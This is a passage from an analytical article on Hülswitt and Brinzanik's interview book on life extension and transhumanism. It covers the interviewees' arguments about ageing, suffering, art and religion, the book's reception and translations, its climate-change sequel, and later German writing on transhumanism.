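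Vaupel forecast that most of today's newborns would live past 100. He left any slowing of ageing out of his calculation, although he thought it possible. His forecast agrees with the sum above, and both assume that life expectancy will keep rising at the old rate for about another century. One reason to doubt this is that part of the historical rise came from a steep fall in child mortality, as Knell and Weber point out. Rich countries have few infant deaths left to prevent, and saving a ninety-year-old raises life expectancy far less than saving an infant.

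Growth in life expectancy has already slowed in the United States, from about 0.3 per cent a year half a century ago to about 0.05 per cent in recent years, according to *Healthy Long-Lived Human Beings* (2022). At a life expectancy of 77, that means a gain of two weeks per year instead of three months. The paper estimates that Americans may need more than 200 years to reach a life expectancy of 100, but at a constant 0.05 per cent they would need over 500. The United States does worse than most rich countries, so its figures do not show what will happen in Japan or Germany, and children born in 2010 will not turn 100 until 2110. Still, Vaupel's forecast now looks optimistic unless someone finds a way to slow ageing itself.

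He was relaxed about overpopulation. He thought the world's population was unlikely to exceed nine or ten billion, and that people would afterwards worry about it being too small. In Brinzanik and Hülswitt's summary, he supports this by claiming that most people already lived in countries with more deaths than births. That was not true in 2010, when births outnumbered deaths in China, India and the United States. He probably meant countries where couples have too few children to replace themselves. His reassurance also applies only to lifespans of about a hundred years. If the number of births per year stays constant, the population eventually equals that number multiplied by the average lifespan, so lives of 400 years instead of 80 would mean five times as many people.

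### Relief of suffering and its price

Bert Gordijn considers the relief of suffering a basic principle of ethics, and Gems starts from the same principle. Slower ageing would prevent illness on a scale that he compares with the effect of antibiotics, but it would inevitably lengthen life too, perhaps by a great deal. Because he gives the relief of suffering much more moral weight, he thinks people must accept the longer life as a side effect, even if they do not particularly want it.

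Gems admits two difficulties. A drug that slows ageing might lengthen the period of disability at the end of life as well as the healthy years. The research would also have no natural end. Doctors could stop working on smallpox once they had eradicated it, but people who age more slowly would still die of cancer or dementia, only later. The duty to relieve their suffering would then require slowing ageing further. Gems finds this unsettling but does not consider it a reason to stop the research.

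Gordijn is less willing to accept everything the principle implies. He sees technology becoming more like people and people becoming more like artefacts, while legislation and public debate fall far behind. This worry is a reason for society to slow down the same research that his principle supports. If Gems is right that treatment and enhancement are inseparable here, Gordijn cannot resolve the conflict by allowing treatment and forbidding enhancement.

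Ad Aertsen gives the best reply to Gordijn's worry. In his view, what people accept as natural is a matter of convention. He told Hülswitt and Brinzanik that he functions much worse without his glasses, and wondered whether he was natural only when he took them off. He also wouldn't object if someone called Captain Ahab a cyborg, a mixture of human and machine, because of Ahab's artificial leg.

He did not think that science was out of control either. Reviewers examine every grant application, a regional authority has to approve each animal experiment, and an ethics committee assesses every study on patients. These checks address the fear of reckless researchers, but Gordijn's concern is wider. Such committees judge one project at a time, so a society could approve a thousand sensible projects without ever discussing their combined effect.

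### Boredom, love and art

The philosopher Aaron Ben-Ze'ev did not expect a very long life to be boring, provided that people stay healthy and learn to fill their time with many complex, and therefore interesting, activities. The cover text of Knell and Weber's anthology is more sceptical and includes the question of whether professional tennis players would really enjoy playing 25 per cent more matches. Ben-Ze'ev could answer that the players should take up something else. But his view depends on people learning to do so, and many fail to acquire absorbing interests in 80 years. It also depends on good health, which Gems cannot promise for the final years.

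Ben-Ze'ev predicted a comeback of love. He argued that people may spend a short life with someone they do not really love, but hardly anyone would do so for a very long one. This argument plausibly suggests that loveless couples would separate, but it does not show that people would love each other for longer. A couple who were happy for fifty years might still part after a hundred and fifty.

The novelist Hans-Ulrich Treichel thought that immortal people would lack the "existential disquiet" (translated) from which art comes, and that their art would serve only as decoration. This agrees with Hülswitt's starting idea that the fear of death drives storytelling. But Treichel's conclusion holds only for people who cannot die. Someone who had stopped ageing could still die in an accident, and might fear this more than people do now because there would be more years to lose. Love and guilt would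 also remain as subjects for art, even if nobody died.

The artist Daan Roosegaarde answers differently in his work. His interactive installations anticipate technical progress and criticise it. Brinzanik and Hülswitt write that he also demonstrates how a technical environment changes people's identity and gives them new, authentic experiences. Such art is more than decoration, and it unsettles people through technology rather than death. However, its audience is mortal, so it cannot prove Treichel wrong about immortals.

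### What a physical account leaves out

The Jesuit Friedhelm Mennekes warned against reducing human beings to their physical functions, because "the transrational" (translated) then gets lost. He presumably meant the aspects of a person that reason and measurement cannot reach.

Aertsen disagreed, saying that the head contains only cells, connections and activity. He argued that anyone who looks for more ends up imagining a little spectator who sits in the brain and watches a film, and that no such spectator exists. He compared a decision in the brain to an election won by a single vote, where it makes no sense to ask which voter decided it. This is a strong argument against a hidden spectator, but Mennekes's position does not depend on one, and Aertsen himself had no scientific account of consciousness.

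Mennekes also denied that religion would lose its function if nobody died. Kurzweil had told Hülswitt that people invented theories such as rebirth and heaven because they could see no way to prevent death. If that were religion's only purpose, a cure for ageing would make it superfluous. Mennekes answered that the Bible's idea of life includes overcoming death in a broader sense that goes beyond this life. Biologists cannot test this claim, and a longer life would not refute it.

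Mennekes asked in the conversation how he, as a more complex individual in a complex world, could find a more complex morality. In the preface, Hülswitt calls finding one probably the greatest task facing the inhabitants of the planet. The question is also a good one for Gems, who relies on the single principle of relieving suffering to justify a very large change.

### Four hundred years

When Hülswitt asked Aertsen the 400-year question, he specified that Aertsen would stay healthy but would have to let someone refit his body and replace parts of it with more durable materials. This removes frailty, the usual objection to great age, so people have to decide whether they want to live that long.

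Roosegaarde had no hesitation. "Yeah, longer is better. Plug me in, baby!" he says in a quotation on Suhrkamp's page for foreign publishers. Treichel also agreed, but wanted to be sure he could still die. This is consistent with his view of art, since the disquiet would remain if a 400-year life still ended in death. Gordijn was not interested. His refusal does not contradict his principle, because a person can support relieving other people's suffering without wanting to live three centuries longer.

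The refitting did not trouble Aertsen, as his dentist had just taken some things out and replaced them. He was more worried that the world would fill up if old people no longer died, and he did not want to live as people do in New York or Tokyo. Brinzanik offered him the option of choosing when to die, which was close to what Treichel wanted, but Aertsen said he would rather leave that to biology. Hülswitt then suggested that he might feel under pressure if others stayed young while he aged. Aertsen talked about access instead, saying he would not like to decide who received the treatment, or to let anyone he knew decide.

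The answers are a poor guide to what the four would do. They were asked about three extra centuries at once, whereas a real treatment would probably offer a healthy person a few more years at a time, which is much harder to refuse. Gems calls it an error of youth to think that old people are ready to accept the illnesses of age. Roosegaarde's "longer is better" is no more reliable. *The irrationality of human confidence that an ageless existence would be better* (2024) argues that people cannot know whether life without ageing would be better or worse, so it is irrational to work towards it. The premise is reasonable, but the conclusion is too strong for a life of 400 years, because people could try the longer life gradually and stop the treatment if they disliked it.

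### Canetti's hope and the authors' worry

At the end of their essay, Brinzanik and Hülswitt bring in Elias Canetti, the Nobel laureate in literature, who considered death the greatest injustice and saw the human being as a creature of transformation. He imagined that a life of 200 or 300 years would be incomparably fuller and richer than today's, and he was sure that biology would make it possible in the foreseeable future.

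Brinzanik and Hülswitt doubt that a longer life would be "fuller and richer". Taking up Gordijn's idea of people turning into artefacts, they describe estrangement as a vicious circle. People whom technology has estranged from the world accumulate years, money and power in the hope of finding fulfilment later, but this estranges them further, so a longer life would add to their discontent.

They give no evidence that technology in the body estranges people. The implants Aertsen described seem to do the opposite, since a deaf person who learns to hear with one gains contact with other people. The rest of the circle is more convincing because it does not depend on implants. People already postpone a satisfying life until they have more money or a better position, and with 400 years ahead of them they could postpone it much longer.

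## Reception and place among German-language books on transhumanism

The most prominent article about the book is the one in which Brinzanik and Hülswitt voiced that worry themselves. Spiegel Online, the partner of the series, published it on 24 August 2010. The introduction under the headline describes it as their "edition-unseld-Essay", so an attentive reader could tell who wrote it. But someone who did not know about the partnership could easily have taken it for ordinary science journalism, since most of it deals with research on ageing. It is a good summary of the book, but it cannot count as a review because Brinzanik and Hülswitt were describing their own work.

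Independent reviews are much harder to find. Web searches for the book together with the names of the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung*, the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, the *taz*, Deutschlandfunk Kultur and Perlentaucher, a website that summarises German newspapers' book reviews, found none. Reviews may exist in the *Neue Zürcher Zeitung*, *Die Zeit*, literaturkritik.de or *Spektrum der Wissenschaft*, which the searches did not cover, and a broadcast or printed review from 2010 may have left no trace online.

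### Praise from the people in the book

Suhrkamp's catalogue for the Frankfurt Book Fair, *Foreign Rights Information* (2010), carries endorsements from Aaron Ben-Ze'ev, James Vaupel, Hans Schöler, Bert Gordijn and Peter Gruss, all of whom are interviewed in the book. Vaupel acknowledged this by ending his list of the distinguished contributors with "demographer me".

The endorsements are weak evidence of the book's quality, but they indicate that at least five of the fourteen interviewees were content with the editing. Hülswitt and Brinzanik had turned long conversations, some of them translated, into finished chapters, and an interviewee who felt misrepresented would hardly have recommended the result to publishers abroad. Kurzweil is not one of the five, which means little, because Suhrkamp may never have asked him.

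Each of the five also recommends the book for a slightly different reason. Gruss praises it as a debate about ageing and demographic change. Gordijn is concerned that science might permanently alter our idea of the human body and mind, and wants as many people as possible to discuss it. Vaupel values learning what scientists do and do not consider likely. Schöler, a stem cell researcher, stresses the point Hülswitt had wanted the book to demonstrate, that natural science, philosophy, art and religion belong closely together on questions of illness and death.

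The catalogue also gives two web addresses. One belongs to the Goethe-Institut, Germany's cultural institute abroad, which had a page on the subject under the English name "man-and-technology". The other leads to the Spiegel Online essay, which Hülswitt and Brinzanik wrote themselves, so it didn't offer foreign publishers an independent German opinion of the book.

### Four sales and one translation

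Suhrkamp offered foreign publishers summaries in English, French, Polish and Czech. At the time of the fair, it had sold the book only to Kniha Zlín, a Czech firm. Suhrkamp now also lists buyers for Turkey (Iletisim), Israel (Hakibbutz Hameuchad) and the Arabic-speaking world (NCT). It lists no sales for English, French or Polish, although Vaupel had been sure that the book would find many readers in the "Anglo-American world".

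The Czech translation, *Budeme žít věčně?*, by Eva Hermanová, appeared in 2012 as volume 14 of the Tema series. It has 245 pages and includes short biographies of Hülswitt, Brinzanik and the people they interviewed. It is uncertain whether the Turkish, Hebrew and Arabic editions came out. Brief searches find no record of them, and a publisher can buy the rights to a book and never print it.

The book left few visible traces in scholarship. *Literaturliste*, a University of Innsbruck reading list, includes works on immortality and technology published as late as 2014, but it lists Hülswitt's 2008 newspaper interview with Kurzweil instead of the book that grew from it. That choice suits readers who mainly want Kurzweil's own words, but it leaves out the thirteen people who could have put those words in context. Halverson did not use the book's interviews either when she examined Hülswitt's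 narrative theory. Two cases are too few to measure the book's influence, and scholarly citations would not show its effect on the general readers for whom Brinzanik was writing.

### A sequel on stage

The clearest sign of support for the project is that Suhrkamp published a second volume, Brinzanik and Hülswitt's *Will We Save The Earth?* (2011), on climate change, scarce resources and the technologies that might help. It has 200 pages, about a third fewer than the first. The publication date is uncertain, because Germany's Federal Cultural Foundation, which organised a series of events with Suhrkamp to accompany the book, dates it to 2012.

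Hülswitt's idea of "Real Fiction" carried over to the new subject. Suhrkamp writes in its description of the sequel that the era of great stories is apparently over, but that forecasts of shortages and a changing climate add up to the greatest catastrophe story of the present. Like Kurzweil's forecast, this story rests on data and models and concerns events that have not happened yet. But the first book starts from a promise and the sequel from a threat. People can decline to live for 400 years, as Gordijn did, but they cannot opt out of a changing climate.

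The choice of speakers had changed too. The Federal Cultural Foundation's *Will We Save the Earth?* lists fourteen people whom Hülswitt and Brinzanik interviewed for the book and an accompanying film, including the atmospheric chemist Paul Crutzen, the geneticist George Church and the novelist T. C. Boyle. Hülswitt had regretted that only men spoke in the first book and that it largely ignored the economy. He and Brinzanik had at least begun to correct both faults, since two of the fourteen, Carla Gomes and Sybil Seitzinger, are women, and another, Tim Jackson, is an economist.

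The foundation's flyer *Werden wir die Erde retten?* lists three theatres as venues for the events: the neues theater in Halle, the Theater Freiburg and the Münchner Kammerspiele. The filmmaker Gunther Kreis had recorded interviews with the book's speakers and with people from many other occupations. The media artist Florian Thalhofer arranged clips from these interviews in a format called the Korsakow Show. On stage, the authors and invited experts discussed the clips, and the audience could influence where the conversation went next.

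The first volume resembled a Korsakow film, and its interviews also existed in that form, since Kreis had already made an interactive film to accompany the book. The stage version let the audience ask questions. A reader who finds Aertsen's answer on uploading evasive cannot ask him another question, but a spectator in Freiburg could question the experts in the room. Those who appeared only on film still could not reply, which put them in the same position as Kurzweil in the first book.

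Deutschlandradio Kultur, DRadio Wissen and the weekly *der Freitag* were media partners of the series. This surely brought the sequel more publicity, but it means their coverage, like Spiegel Online's, would not be entirely independent.

### Interviews beside essays

Suhrkamp had published Knell and Weber's anthology *Länger leben?* a year before the interviews. David Gems contributed to both, but the anthology appeared in the publisher's academic paperback series and consists of essays, in which writers can define terms and follow an argument to its end. Knell and Weber, for example, distinguish between replacing worn-out parts of the body and slowing its ageing. This distinction would be very useful to someone reading the chapters with Schöler and Gems one after the other, but a book made only of conversations has no obvious place for it. Suhrkamp had distinguished between its series in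 much the same way in the dispute over Beckermann's book.

Unlike an essayist, however, an interviewee can be interrupted with questions. In Hülswitt and Brinzanik's book, Aertsen lists his open questions about nerve cells only after Hülswitt asks whether he means knowledge of how the cells interact. An essayist might have been as specific, but in the interview readers can see which question prompted the answer. They also learn things that an academic essay would normally leave out, such as whether the speaker would like to live for 400 years.

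The volume immediately before *Werden wir ewig leben?* in edition unseld, number 29, is also about people and technology. *Zwischen Mensch und Maschine* ("Between Human and Machine") is an essay by the philosopher Oliver Müller on the fortunes and misfortunes of *homo faber*, the human being as a maker of things. As a single author, Müller has to reconcile his own claims. If he wanted both to relieve suffering and to slow down the technology that relieves it, critics could demand that he explain how. Gordijn holds both views in the interview book, but he is an interviewee, and Hülswitt and Brinzanik express no opinion. Their book does offer a biologist, a priest and an artist who answer from their own experience, which Müller's essay could not. The two volumes complement each other well because the interviews add breadth to the essay's argument.

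Jens Schanze's documentary *Plug & Pray*, which is on the Innsbruck list, also features Kurzweil. Schanze sets him against Joseph Weizenbaum, the computer scientist who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA in the 1960s and later became a severe critic of his own field. Weizenbaum believed that people should never hand over certain tasks to computers, even if computers could do them. More research could eventually answer Aertsen's objection that researchers know too little to copy a brain, but it could not answer Weizenbaum's. Nobody in the interview book opposes the technology as firmly as Weizenbaum. Gordijn comes closest, but his principle of relieving suffering keeps him from rejecting it outright. The book instead gives detail about the biology on which Kurzweil's medical promise depends, with separate chapters on stem cells, ageing and life expectancy, which a film about computers and robots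 has less reason to cover.

Interviews with scientists remained a popular form in Germany. The science writer Stefan Klein later published the collection *»Wir könnten unsterblich sein«* ("We Could Be Immortal"). According to Goodreads, the subtitle describes it as conversations with scientists about the riddle of the human being. It covers a wider subject than Hülswitt and Brinzanik's book, with a narrower group of speakers. Hülswitt and Brinzanik's fourteen interviewees include a Jesuit and a novelist, and all of them respond in some way to the same forecast, so readers can compare a priest's answer with a biologist's. A subject as wide as Klein's allows each conversation to follow the scientist's own field, which is an advantage for readers who do not care about Kurzweil.

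### From a forecast to a doctrine

In 2010 Hülswitt and Brinzanik treated transhumanism mainly as Kurzweil's view. He is the only speaker they introduce as a transhumanist in their essay, and they wanted to know how much of his forecast was science. German scholars later examined transhumanism as a body of thought with many authors and its own view of what a human being is. Anna Puzio, who trained in philosophy, theology and German studies, published a 392-page study of this view, *Über-Menschen*, in 2022. It developed from her academic thesis.

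The journal *Ethik und Gesellschaft* reviewed Puzio's book under the title *›Superhappiness‹, ›Superintelligenz‹ und ›nichts weiter als ein Haufen Neuronen und Synapsen‹*. The reviewer considers the book long overdue on the German market and values Puzio's diligence in gathering and analysing a scattered, mostly English-language literature. Hülswitt and Brinzanik had not met this need or tried to. Readers who want to know what transhumanists believe and where they disagree will learn far more from Puzio than from Hülswitt and Brinzanik's fourteen interviews, only one of which is with a declared transhumanist.

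The last part of the review's title means "nothing more than a heap of neurons and synapses". The reviewer offers the whole title as a simple summary of how transhumanism defines the human being, and contrasts it with a sentence Puzio quotes from the psychiatrist Erwin Straus: "the human being thinks, not the brain" (translated). Friedhelm Mennekes would probably have agreed with Straus. But the interviews show that people can accept the title's description of the human being and still reject the transhumanist programme. Aertsen's view of the head is just as physical, yet he neither hopes for uploading nor wishes for a very long life. This is easier to notice in a conversation with a working brain researcher than in a study of transhumanist writings.

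The tone towards Kurzweil has also become harsher. In 2010 Brinzanik and Hülswitt wrote that his theses sounded daring to Europeans but disturbed Americans less, because American culture was used to pushing boundaries. They compared him to a picture puzzle that keeps switching between seriousness and fantasy. To show his standing in the United States, they mentioned his honorary doctorates and the Singularity University, a study programme on new technologies that he had recently founded with support from Google and NASA.

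The philosopher Thomas Metzinger drew the same contrast between the continents more bluntly in a July interview with Technology Review (2025). He recalled Kurzweil's promise of eternal life and said that anyone who goes about this skilfully can attract sponsors' money and found something. He called it typically American, "ridiculous, but not entirely harmless" (translated).

Metzinger thus sees a business model in what Brinzanik and Hülswitt had cited as evidence of a good reputation. His remark raises the question of who profits when people believe they need not die, which their book hardly addresses. But sponsors can fund sound research as well as nonsense, so sponsorship doesn't show whether the forecast is wrong. The chapters with Gems and Aertsen are more useful for judging that, because they examine what would have to happen in a body or a brain for Kurzweil to be right.

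Metzinger attributed the wish for eternal life partly to gullibility, but he also connected it with the work of the neuroscientist Karl Friston, whose free energy principle describes, roughly, how living things persist by keeping themselves within the range of conditions they expect. If every organism has this tendency to persist, Kurzweil's wish to go on living needs no special explanation. That would be a scientific answer to Hülswitt's opening question in Boston about a rebellion against death, but it would not explain why people want to live for such different lengths of time. Gordijn, for example, was not interested in living for 400 years, though he presumably has the same tendency to persist as Roosegaarde.
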